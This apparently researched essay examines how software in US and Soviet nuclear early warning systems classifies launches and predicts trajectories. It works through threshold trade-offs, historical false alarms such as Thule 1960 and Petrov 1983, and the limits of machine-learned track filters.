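# Automated decision support in nuclear early warning: what software decides and how it fails

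## What an early warning system does, and where alerting ends and decision support begins

A nuclear early warning system is the set of sensors, computers, communication links and command posts that a state uses to detect a missile attack and report it to its leaders. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders control nuclear forces. The United States and Russia run large early warning systems that they built during the Cold War. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cites estimates of more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems in American NC3 alone. China has a simpler arrangement with less old hardware to refit, and India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political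 centres.

Tactical warning is warning that missiles are already in flight, while strategic warning is warning that an adversary is preparing to attack. Usage varies, and Saltini and colleagues also use "strategic warning" for the detection of launches.

### The parts of the system and the time available

Much of the public description of the American early warning system goes back to an investigation by US senators Hart and Goldwater after two false alerts in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), divided the system into three segments: sensors that detect launches, computer centres and communication links that analyse and distribute the data, and command posts where officers assess what the data imply.

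The sensors work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. Ground-based radars then track the missile itself, providing separate evidence that can confirm or contradict the satellite data (the military calls this dual phenomenology). In 1980 the radars included the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which watched for intercontinental ballistic missiles, and PAVE PAWS, which watched for missiles launched from submarines off the east and west coasts. Two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico, and another radar would detect intercontinental missiles near the end of their flight.

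Four command posts received the results. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses missile warning data for North America, did most of the analysis inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie. NORAD's computer system was already outdated when it came on line in 1979, because planners had conceived it in 1968.

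An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. Hart and Goldwater expected satellites to detect it shortly after launch and BMEWS several minutes later, so part of the half hour is gone before radar can confirm anything. A submarine can fire from much closer. In their unclassified text, the senators describe its missiles' flight time only as short and less than an intercontinental missile's. They add that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts, so the warning system might be intact only for the first part of an attack. In the remaining time, officers must confirm the data and confer, someone must reach the president, the president must decide, and the order must travel to the forces. Launch under attack, the option of firing missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, depends on finishing all of those steps in time.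 This time pressure brought computers into warning, and it also makes their errors hard to correct.

### An alarm that reported explosions

A pure alerting system reports that a sensor has detected a certain condition and leaves people to interpret it. Decision support software interprets data, rates a threat or suggests actions for a person who makes the decision. The American warning system closest to pure alerting was the Bomb Alarm System, which the telegraph company Western Union began designing in 1959.

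The Bomb Alarm System told commanders whether and where a nuclear weapon had already exploded, but did not detect missiles. NORAD's declassified history of the period dates its operational start to 1 September 1962, after tests in August. The history lists sensors at 98 locations in the continental United States and at the BMEWS radar sites at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. computer.rip's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022), an article on a technology blog, counts 99 locations instead. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* dates the system's operation from 1961 to 1967 and also includes a radar site in the United Kingdom.

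Each sensor was a small white canister on a building or telegraph pole, with a lens on top and photocells inside. A nuclear explosion gives off light and heat in two pulses, a fast, short one and then a slower, longer one. Clarence Deibert, the engineer in charge of the design, explained in 1963 that no natural source of thermal radiation produces this pattern. Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* describes how he built the system around it. Each canister normally sent a steady tone over a commercial telephone or telegraph line to a nearby station to signal that no explosion had occurred. If the photocells registered the double pulse, the canister sent two different tones in quick succession, before the blast could destroy it, and the site's display turned red on maps at the Pentagon, NORAD and SAC. Western Union placed the sensors in triangles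 around each city or base, far enough apart that two should survive to report if the bomb destroyed the third.

The output was only a place, a time and a colour. The officers in front of the map had to judge whose weapon it was, whether more were coming and what to do about it. The Air Force museum says the system was meant to help leaders decide how to respond and avoid a mistaken launch, which is a sensible use for an instrument that reports only after a detonation. Officers also had to interpret a loss of contact. Atlas Obscura retells a case from the journalist Eric Schlosser in which the failure of one AT&T switch cut off a major command post, and military leaders wrongly concluded that an attack had taken place, although no sensor had reported anything.

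Even this device interpreted its input. According to the museum, its photocells reacted only to the flash of a nuclear explosion, so lightning, sunlight and electrical surges did not set it off. Western Union's engineers had built assumptions about what a nuclear explosion looks like into the hardware, and every red light depended on them. Alerting and decision support therefore differ only in degree. Decision support puts more inference between the sensor reading and the claim that reaches the officer, so the officer would have to redo more reasoning to check the claim.

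The Air Force was also developing another detonation reporting system, 477L, which would have relied on far more inference than the Bomb Alarm System to report the same kind of event. In February 1962 it gave General Electric a contract for a prototype with seismic, optical and electromagnetic sensors at four sites around Washington and a centre to process their data. A planned second phase would have covered target areas across the United States and Canada and supplied data for attack assessment, fallout warning and damage assessment. According to NORAD's history, this phase went back to its programme office for more study.

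Satellites took over the work of detecting nuclear detonations by the late 1960s. According to computer.rip, GPS and other military satellites now watch for the flash with optical sensors and look for an X-ray pulse to confirm it. Reporting detonations has remained part of missile warning. A Nautilus Institute essay on a missile warning instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which now commands US nuclear forces, describes a procedure for reporting nuclear detonations alongside those for launches.

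### A system that characterises an attack

The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA), which serves NORAD at Cheyenne Mountain, goes well beyond alerting into decision support. According to a US government notice to contractors, reposted by InstantMarkets as *Request for Information RFI for FA872323R0003 Missile Warning MWMissile Tracking MTEnhancement Integration*, the system correlates launch and surveillance data from certified sources, assesses the nature of an attack, and sends warnings to the American and Canadian leadership and to military commands. The notice also lists "decision aids" among the functions of ITW/AA and related older systems.

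Saltini and colleagues describe some of the steps. When sensors report a launch, the software calculates each missile's trajectory and predicts where and when it will land. Analytical tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases to check whether the alert is genuine. Preset thresholds, such as the strength of a heat signal, determine when the system generates an alert and how far up the chain of command it goes. Other software in the command centres presents leaders with response options and their consequences, and once a person has decided, further programs compose the authenticated order.

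A message such as "four missiles, these targets, eleven minutes" (an invented example) tells an officer more than a red light over a city would. It contains at least three inferences: that the heat sources were missiles, that the tracks belong to separate objects, and that the missiles will follow the predicted paths. Software makes these inferences before the officer sees the message. This is subtask delegation, in which software settles one step of a decision while a person keeps the final one. It can happen without a policy decision to hand over nuclear authority, and it tends to grow by small additions. For example, the U.S. Air Force's 2021 budget request listed a new project to integrate data feeds from C2BMC, the command network of US missile defence, into ITW/AA.

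The "unambiguous" warning in official descriptions of ITW/AA is a requirement, not a measurement of how the system performs. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the warning task would always produce some ambiguities.

### False positives and misses

A warning system can report an attack or launch that is not happening (a false positive) or fail to report a real one (a miss). Any device that sorts signals trades one error against the other. Suppose the software gives each signal a score *s* for how closely it resembles a missile launch and reports a launch when *s* exceeds a threshold *t*. Lowering *t* catches more launches but also lets through more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. A threshold can eliminate both errors only if every launch scores higher than every other signal.

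Hart and Goldwater describe missile warning satellites that compare each infrared signal with signatures from earlier Soviet missiles, and they note that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce similar signals. They call it a continuing problem to avoid missing a launch without flooding the system with irrelevant data. The Bomb Alarm System had an easier task because no natural phenomenon imitates the double pulse of light from a nuclear explosion.

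Whether a warning is a false positive depends on what it is supposed to report. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the data from one of them suggested a possible threat to North America. The warning was correct as a report of a launch but a false positive as a report of an attack. Software that both detects launches and assesses whether they are attacks can get one right and the other wrong, and an officer who sees only the combined result cannot tell which part failed.

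### Four stages of automation

A device the Army built in the same period interpreted less than the Bomb Alarm System but acted on its own, so a single scale from alerting to decision support is not quite enough to describe both. The article *Nuclear Bomb Alarm Systems*, from the Army Signal Research and Development Laboratory, describes a detector for underground installations that recognised a nuclear explosion in the immediate vicinity and switched on protective equipment, but gave neither the location nor the direction of the blast.

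Human-factors researchers classify such cases by which part of a task a machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent. The Army's detector combined simple acquisition with fully automatic action. The Bomb Alarm System automated acquisition and a little analysis. ITW/AA automates a great deal of analysis, and the option software in command centres extends to selecting a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. An officer who used to read signals and now reads conclusions has to judge the software.

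The table places the main subtasks of early warning on this scale. The last column shows who had the authority to set the result aside, based mostly on American practice in the 1980s.

| Subtask | Input | Output of the software | Stage | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a signal is a missile launch | Infrared signal from a satellite | Launch report, or no report | Acquisition and analysis | NORAD Command Director, after checking with the sensor sites |
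| Predicting where a missile is going | Satellite and radar tracks | Predicted impact area and time to impact | Analysis | NORAD Command Director or commander |
| Combining several sensors | Reports from satellites and radars | One track or one assessment | Analysis | NORAD commander |
| Passing the assessment to command posts | NORAD's processed data | Missile counts on displays elsewhere | Acquisition, for the officers who receive it | Duty officers at each command post |
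| Estimating whether an adversary intends to attack | Intelligence reports, force movements | Rating of the likelihood of attack | Analysis | Intelligence analysts and the leaders they brief |
| Preparing responses and launch options | Attack assessment, status of own forces | Options with consequences; a formatted order | Selection of a decision; action | Commanders for protective steps; the president for nuclear use |

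The authority to overrule a warning is of little use to an officer who has no evidence to check the warning against. In 1980 the satellites and PAVE PAWS sent their data directly to all four command posts, so a duty officer at SAC could compare the raw reports with NORAD's version. The other sensors sent their data only to NORAD. An officer elsewhere who doubted NORAD's reading of that data could telephone, but had nothing to check it against.

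The people in the last column can reject a report that appears on a screen, but in a miss, the software has discarded the signal, so nothing appears for them to judge.

### The three conferences

Officers did their overruling in conference calls. Hart and Goldwater describe three kinds, each bringing in more senior people than the one before.

A missile display conference linked the duty officers of the command posts so they could evaluate sensor data together. According to *Defensive Watch* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the NORAD Command Director contacted the sensor sites as soon as a launch appeared, while the Pentagon's command centre opened the conference. The director then told the others whether the launch threatened North America. The conference ended once NORAD's commander had judged whether the data showed a threat.

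If the commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to determine the nature of the threat and could order preliminary steps to help forces survive an attack. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in all senior personnel, including the president. When the senators reported in October 1980, no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

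The numbers fall steeply from one level to the next:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

There were about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980, an increase that Hart and Goldwater do not explain. Some followed changes to the sensors' position or configuration, which could produce odd data, and the rest followed real physical phenomena that turned out to be harmless. Of the 147 conferences on possible threats, at most four led to a threat assessment conference. A decaying rocket body prompted one of the four threat assessment conferences, the Soviet training launch prompted another, and faults in NORAD's own computer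 and communications equipment prompted the other two.

These figures support the senators' claim that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only people could order action. They also show that software picked out the signals that the duty officers and NORAD's commander evaluated several times a day. Those officers then judged which signals warranted a threat assessment conference, roughly once in five months. Software and officers would therefore have sorted the signals several times before a president joined a call. The table counts false alarms but not misses, because nobody convenes a conference about a signal that the system failed to report.

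### Rules, learning and generated text

People use "artificial intelligence" for at least three kinds of software, and the evidence for their use in early warning differs sharply. Rule-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as to report a launch if the heat signal exceeds a set value and moves in a certain way. Machine-learning software fits its rules to example data, so nobody writes the decisive rule down. Generative models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning systems that produce new text or images. The older method of matching infrared signals against stored Soviet signatures falls near the boundary between rule-based software and machine learning, because it relied on examples but engineers chose what to compare and how.

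The most direct public statement about current use comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the summary of an unclassified workshop that brought together 30 people from government, universities and think tanks in February 2025. It gives three different degrees of confidence:

- The United States uses rule-based software in several parts of its nuclear forces, including the fusion of data for tactical warning.
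- It is "likely" exploring machine learning and deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks.
- Whether it is considering generative models is unclear.

Workshop participants also judged much of the American system too old to support AI systems in operation right away.

Saltini and colleagues expect more, but they acknowledge that they are inferring this from official priorities because much of NC3 is classified. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernising NC3, with humans keeping the final authority over nuclear use. From this and similar statements, they conclude that warning systems will use AI to combine sensor data and reduce false positives. In one case they predict that the next version of a Navy data link will probably incorporate AI, although its manufacturer does not mention AI. They also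 cite agreements that give US nuclear weapons laboratories access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but those agreements concern research and risk evaluation and are weak evidence about what runs in a warning centre. Saltini and colleagues make a reasonable case that the military wants machine learning in early warning, but they do not document a working example.

The risks of early warning are hard to separate from those of decision support. The Federation's workshop classed early warning as a "low-stakes" use of AI, on the ground that its rule-based software merely combines streams of data, and classed planning, targeting and decision support as risky. But combining data streams is a form of analysis, and decision support software works on the results, so any mistake in them is passed on as established fact.

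Outsiders can do little to test any of these claims. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* examines STRATCOM's requirements for testing nuclear weapon systems and their command links. It finds public evidence that the tests take place regularly, but the quantitative results remain classified. According to the analysis, it is still unclear how the military would measure the reliability of an AI algorithm in the same system.

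## Deciding whether a signal is a missile launch

Warning of a missile attack normally starts when an infrared satellite detects a heat signal. American warning satellites have mostly orbited about 22,000 miles up, where each one stays above the same region (The Cipher Brief, *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*). The first operational satellite of the Defense Support Program (DSP) dates from 1971, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a declassified study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. The US Space Force has now retired the last two DSP satellites (Albon 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which the Pentagon developed to replace DSP, provides more detailed data.

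Wainstein and colleagues expected satellites to give perhaps 27 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile, compared with about 15 from the BMEWS radars. For much of the roughly 12 minutes between the two, the heat detected by satellites may be the only evidence of a launch, because the radars that could confirm it have not yet detected the missile.

Software compares a signal with the stored signatures of earlier missiles. It cannot rely on brightness alone, because the sensor also detects fires, gas flares, jet engines and sunlight reflected from clouds. It can also use how the signal changes from one observation to the next and whether its source moves. The military has to choose how close a match counts as a launch.

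### A worked example of the threshold

Suppose the satellites register 10,000 heat events a day that are not missiles, and the software scores each event by how closely it resembles a launch. The scores of these background events follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of real launches follow one with the same standard deviation but a mean of 4. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any system that sorts signals by score.

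If *t* is the threshold and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

- false detections per day = 10,000 × (1 − Φ(*t*))
- share of launches missed = Φ(*t* − 4)

A threshold of 3 gives about 13.5 false detections a day and misses 16 percent of launches. Lowering it to 2.5 reduces the misses to 7 percent but raises the false detections to about 62 a day. If there is one real launch a day on average, the lower threshold adds about 530 false detections for each extra launch it catches.

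Even the stricter setting produces mostly false reports, because background events are much more common than launches. With one launch a day, about 6 percent of reports correspond to real launches at a threshold of 3, and fewer than 2 percent do at 2.5. Most real launches are tests and space launches, so the share of reports that represent an attack is far smaller.

A better sensor can ease the trade-off by moving the two curves apart. Sharper images or an additional infrared band might raise the average launch score from 4 to 6 without changing the background scores.

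| Average launch score | Threshold | False detections per day | Launches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 62 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 13.5 | 16% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 13.5 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.03 (about one a month) | 7% |

With the original sensor, the operators must accept missing half of all launches to limit false detections to one every three days. With the better sensor, they can limit false detections to one a month and miss 7 percent of launches.

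A more sensitive sensor does not necessarily separate the curves, though. It may simply pick up fainter fires and reflections along with fainter missiles. If it registers 100,000 background events a day instead of 10,000 and the curves stay where they were, a threshold of 3 produces 135 false detections a day. John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, described this effect to the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024: the more sensitive the sensors become, the more false tracks they produce. (A track is a series of detections that software has attributed to one moving object.)

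### What the public counts can tell

No government publishes such curves for its own warning system. For the American system, the nearest public substitute is Hart and Goldwater's count of 3,703 routine missile display conferences and 147 conferences on possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980.

The senators do not break the routine conferences down by cause or say how many signals the software discarded before anyone convened a conference, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from their report. The counts suggest that the military had set its thresholds low and accepted several interruptions a day as a result.

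Misses are even harder to find in public records. Wainstein and colleagues give a figure for an over-the-horizon radio system that the United States brought into service in 1968. Transmitters on one side of the Soviet Union and China bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to receivers on the other side, and a missile rising through the beam disturbed them. In 1966 and 1967 the system reported 198 of 210 Soviet intercontinental missile tests, so it missed about 6 percent. Another source must have detected the other 12, since the system's own reports could not have revealed them.

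### The Moon over Thule, 1960

Radar software has to decide whether an echo comes from a missile, just as infrared software does with a heat signal. On 5 October 1960, days after the BMEWS site at Thule in Greenland began initial operations, its radar received strong echoes from the rising Moon. The system misidentified them as a potential missile threat.

The designers had expected false alarms, but not one from the Moon. According to Ray's Air Force history, *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, the service's 1957 requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. His summary does not mention the Moon, which was about a hundred times farther away than anything the radars were supposed to detect.

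A radar measures distance by timing the echo. An echo from the edge of the Thule search radars' estimated range, 2,500 nautical miles, returns in about 0.03 seconds. The Moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. By then, a radar that transmits many pulses a second has sent many more, and its receiver can match the late echo to a recent pulse and place the object far too close. Time reported that the Moon appeared on the screens exactly as missiles at a much shorter distance might have, which fits this explanation.

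Thule was also incomplete. The original design paired the large search radars with tracking radars, which would follow individual objects and reduce false alarms. Thule opened without tracking radars because of budget limits. Construction of its first one began in the month of the false alarm and finished in July 1961. The Air Force did not declare the site capable of automatic operation until 30 January 1961.

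Accounts of the reaction vary widely. Time describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways, until the engineer Brainerd Holmes worked out the cause by telephone from his home. Time's *Actuals* reports that a CBS television programme re-created the night with more than a hundred unknown objects on NORAD's screens. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) states that the radar's signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty, but notes that some sources describe calm checking and others a sense of panic.

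Wainstein and colleagues give a less dramatic account. The system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Their study is the best of these sources because they wrote it for the Pentagon with access to classified material, although they devote only a few sentences to the incident. The 99.9 percent figure is hard to reconcile with their account, because a computer that had identified a massive attack with near certainty should have been able to predict roughly where the missiles would land.

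The Air Force then improved the radar's gating, which filters out echoes that cannot come from a target. This was a better remedy than raising a threshold, because a threshold high enough to reject the Moon's echoes would also have rejected some of the weaker echoes from missiles. Filtering out echoes from 240,000 miles away does not make the radar miss any attacking missiles, because none are ever that far away. Engineers could build this filter only after they learned from a false alarm in a working system that the Moon was a problem.

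### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union's Oko early warning satellites travelled in long elliptical orbits, known as Molniya orbits. They viewed the American missile fields near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. American satellites looked down at a bright and varied background. The Soviet viewing angle avoided much of that background but exposed the sensors to sunlight glancing off the tops of high clouds.

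Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko's computers reported an intercontinental missile on its way from the United States, and later four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the system's command centre near Moscow. His job was to watch the satellite network and notify his superiors of an attack. He later recalled that the system had given the alarm its highest reliability rating. Investigators eventually attributed the false alarm to a rare alignment of sunlight, high-altitude clouds and the satellites' orbits.

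Petrov had no direct way to test whether the satellites were wrong. He could ask whether ground radar had detected anything, and it had not, even after several minutes. But Soviet ground radar could not detect missiles below the horizon, and a missile from the United States would have stayed below it for much of its flight. The radar operators would therefore have reported nothing in the first minutes of a real attack too. The lack of radar detections became evidence of a false alarm only as time passed, which left less time to act on it.

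His other reasons did not depend on instruments. His training had taught him to expect an American first strike to use hundreds of missiles at once to destroy the Soviet Union's means of retaliating, so five made little sense. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. His expectation of a large strike was probably his strongest reason, because it was available at once and came from outside the sensor. But it relied on an assumption about American strategy, and it would have misled him if a real attack had begun with a few missiles or if someone had launched five by accident.

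Sources disagree about what Petrov did next. In some accounts he told his superiors that the alarm was false; in others he held the warning back and waited for evidence that never came. Accounts of his treatment by the military also differ in emphasis. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence units and was the first to hear Petrov's report, said that the military had duly noted his correct actions. Petrov said that Votintsev had praised him and promised a reward, but that he received only a reprimand for failing to keep the duty log. He thought a reward would have obliged the military to punish the people responsible for the system.

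How close the incident came to causing a war is a matter of judgement. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, thought it was the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows how his superiors, who feared an American attack at the time, would have responded to a confirmed warning.

The run of five detections shows a weakness in the simple threshold model. The same sunlight could produce all five, so the later ones added almost no evidence of a launch. Software that assumed false detections were independent would treat the later ones as strong confirmation of the first, because at a rate of 13.5 false detections a day, the chance of five in any given five minutes would be about two in a billion. The Soviet remedy was to check the reports against another satellite in geostationary orbit, which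 viewed the same region from a different angle.

### Filters that learn from past tracks

The number of signals has kept growing since then. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to the service's news release *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). These figures imply only five or six real events a month. That looks low for satellites that were monitoring the war in Ukraine, so "real event", which the release does not define, may mean something narrower than any missile launch.

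The release describes a project called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Anita McCorvey, who runs support for the Space Force's warning satellites, proposed it with her team in an internal competition and won $3 million towards its $5.4 million budget. C4ISRNET reported in January 2024 that Northrop Grumman was developing the software for use with SBIRS.

The filter works on tracks that the existing software has formed. It uses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to rate it as real or false. It is trained on records of past tracks that people have sorted into real and false.

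A proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks found that the filter could remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real events. Northrop Grumman's product page *Ground Systems* claims a 70 percent reduction. Neither source explains the difference.

Either figure would help considerably. At the rate the Space Force gives, an 80 percent cut would reduce the load from more than 200 potential events a day to just over 40. Operators would have more time for each one and would be less likely to overlook a real launch. A stricter threshold could not do nearly as well. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3 removes 78 percent of the false detections but more than doubles the misses. A filter that removes 80 percent and loses no real launches must be using information that the old software ignored. In effect, it moves the two curves apart, as a better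 sensor would.

The Space Force has not published enough evidence to support the claim that the filter loses no real events. Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the study had the same mix as daily operations, it would have contained about 83 real events. Finding no losses among 83 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With 3,000 real events, the limit would be 0.1 percent. It is also unclear from the release whether the team tested the filter on tracks it had not used for training. If it did not, the result would mean much less.

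Two sources describe differently what happens to a track that the filter rates as false. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would flag a doubtful track and still present it to an operator, who would make the decision. The Space Force's release describes the aim as reducing the number of false events "presented to operators". The difference matters because an operator can disagree with a label, but if the filter removes the track from the screen, the software has made the decision. Both descriptions could be accurate if the filter hides some tracks and labels others, but neither source says that.

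The Space Force was scheduled to accept the filter for operations by March 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also reported that operational use would start that year. There is no public confirmation that either happened. According to the Space Force's Space Operations Command, its squadron that operates the warning satellites accepted new data processing software in September 2025 as part of a ground system called FORGE. It is unclear whether that software includes the filter. The filter is the best-documented machine-learned launch classifier in American early warning, but although it was funded and had a promising trial, its current status is unknown.

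### Training data without an attack

A classifier of this kind needs examples of both launches and false tracks. With 6,500 potential events a month, the Space Force collects tens of thousands of false tracks a year. Launches are much rarer, but missile tests, space launches and conventional wars provide some. There are no examples of a large nuclear missile attack, because none has taken place.

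Peacetime launches are an imperfect substitute for data from a real attack. Tests usually involve one missile or a few, often from a small number of known sites. An attack could involve hundreds of plumes within minutes, from silos and submarines that no satellite has observed launching a missile. The attacker might also interfere with the sensors. Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could deceive, black out or attack the BMEWS radars, although they add that such interference would itself be a sign of an attack. A classifier trained on isolated peacetime launches might still recognise a missile in those conditions, but its past performance can't demonstrate that.

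Archives also omit launches too faint for the earlier software's threshold, because they hold only the tracks that software formed. If operators wrongly dismissed a real launch, the archive lists it as false, and a classifier trained on it learns to repeat the mistake. A high score against such an archive shows that the new software's output matches past judgements, including the wrong ones.

Simulation can fill some of these gaps. Engineers understand how rocket exhaust radiates and how a satellite's sensor responds, so they can calculate what a known missile would look like if it were launched from a new site, at another time of day or through cloud. They can add artificial plumes to real background images, or simulate 300 launches at once to see whether the software keeps up. They can also vary the angle of the Sun, which would be sensible for finding conditions that could cause another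 false alarm like the one in 1983.

A simulation contains only what its makers thought to include. A simulation of the Thule radar's surroundings based on the 1957 requirement would have included meteors and atmospheric effects but not the Moon. A classifier might then have scored perfectly on the simulated data and failed in its first week at the site. Simulated plumes of a foreign missile also depend on what intelligence agencies know about its motor. Engineers can check these plumes against observed launches, but not if the missile has never flown.

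Stengel said that when countries modify their weapons or introduce new ones, the company has to add them to the training scenarios. Until it does, the filter's results for a new missile are uncertain because they depend on its resemblance to older ones. New sensors may also require retraining, because a filter trained on SBIRS tracks may not be able to handle data from satellites with different orbits and instruments.

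### Confidence outside the training data

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, has requested software that combines data from many sources and issues "confidence-scored alerts" about missile and space threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). People or automated systems could then act on the alerts. The unit wants results within five seconds, and preferably two. The requirements that Peck reports include numerical targets for speed and data volume, but none for false alarms, misses or the accuracy of the confidence scores. The request concerns missile defence broadly and does not show that such software will be used in nuclear warning.

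A confidence score can be extremely high for a signal unlike anything the software has learned from (an out-of-distribution input). The worked example shows why. With 10,000 background events for every launch, the best estimate of the odds that an event with score *s* is a launch follows from comparing the two bell curves:

ln(odds) = 4*s* − 8 − ln(10,000) ≈ 4*s* − 17.2

An event with a score of 4, typical of a launch, has a 23 percent chance of being one. At 5 the chance is 94 percent. If sunlight on a cloud produces a score of 10, the formula gives a chance of about one in eight billion that the event is not a launch. But only about one launch in a billion would score as high as 10, so the signal does not look like a launch either. The formula measures only how much better one explanation fits than the other, so its result does not show when both fit badly.

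Many neural networks end with the same kind of calculation, and although they combine far more features, they can assign just as extreme a probability to an input that belongs to neither category. The formula can also miss a real launch. A new missile with an unusually dim motor might score 0, and the formula would then put the chance that it is a launch at about one in 30 million. If the filter removes tracks with such low probabilities from the screen, it would discard a real missile.

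Petrov faced a similar problem with Oko, although it was not a machine-learning system. Its reliability rating could not account for an effect that its designers had not allowed for. A very high rating may also make it harder for an officer to doubt the alarm, which is a form of automation bias.

Engineers can add a separate test that measures how far a signal lies from anything in the training data and labels distant signals "unfamiliar" instead of forcing them into a category. In the example, the test would catch the score of 10. It needs its own threshold, so it would have its own false positives and misses. It would also flag a new type of missile as readily as an unusual reflection, and a person would still have to decide which it was. The test would miss a reflection that scored 4, because that signal would look like an ordinary launch by every measure available to the software.

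## Predicting where a missile is going

A missile test, a satellite launch and a nuclear attack can all begin with the same kind of heat signal. They differ mainly in how many rockets are launched and where they go. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified government documents, the DSP satellites recorded both, which could help distinguish a test from an attack. So once software has accepted a signal as a launch, it has to work out the rocket's path.

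### From detections to an impact area

Tracking software first decides which detections belong to the same object. It estimates the object's position and speed, calculates where the object should be at the next observation, and compares the result with the new measurement. It then corrects its estimate, making a larger correction when the measurement is more precise relative to the estimate. It can extrapolate the resulting track backwards to a launch point and forwards to an impact area.

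An infrared satellite measures the direction of a heat source but not its distance. To locate a rocket, the software needs a second satellite's view or an assumption about how such rockets usually climb. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, report that the United States had five active DSP satellites at the time instead of the usual three, and that the extra two gave more accurate trajectories over areas of special concern. Radar measures distance as well as direction and can follow a missile after its motor stops, but only once the missile has risen above the radar's horizon.

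Global Zero (2020), which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, has published a timeline of a launch under attack. In it, the BMEWS radars detect the missiles 10 to 15 minutes into the attack, and computers then update the predicted impact areas and targets. The president deliberates between minutes 10 and 17, so the updated predictions would arrive during this deliberation.

Before burnout, when the missile's motor stops, nobody outside the launching country can be sure how much longer the missile will accelerate or whether it will turn. Software can therefore show only the area the missile might still reach, which spreads out from the launch site roughly like a fan. This is apparently what Hart and Goldwater mean by a "threat fan". The launch looks harmless if the fan covers only a test range, but if it covers North America, officers have to treat the launch as a possible attack until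 better data narrow the fan.

### How a small speed error grows

After burnout, a warhead follows a ballistic path, which means that gravity alone shapes its flight until it re-enters the atmosphere. Its speed and direction at burnout then determine where it lands. For a perfectly round Earth that does not rotate and has no air, and for a missile that lands at the same height as its burnout point, the formula is:

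tan(φ/2) = Q sin γ cos γ / (1 − Q cos² γ), with Q = v²r/μ

- φ is the angle at the Earth's centre between the burnout point and the impact point. Multiplying it (in radians) by the Earth's radius of 6,371 km gives the range.
- v is the missile's speed at burnout.
- γ is the angle between its direction of flight and the horizontal at burnout.
- r is its distance from the Earth's centre at burnout.
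- μ describes the strength of the Earth's gravity and equals about 398,600 km³/s².
- Q compares the missile's speed with that of a satellite. It equals 1 at the speed that would keep an object in a circular orbit at that height, about 7.9 km/s near the ground.

If a missile has a burnout speed of 7.2 km/s and an angle of 22.5 degrees, and we ignore the height of burnout, then r is 6,371 km and Q is 0.83. This makes tan(φ/2) almost exactly 1, so φ is 90 degrees and the missile travels a quarter of the way around the Earth, about 10,000 km.

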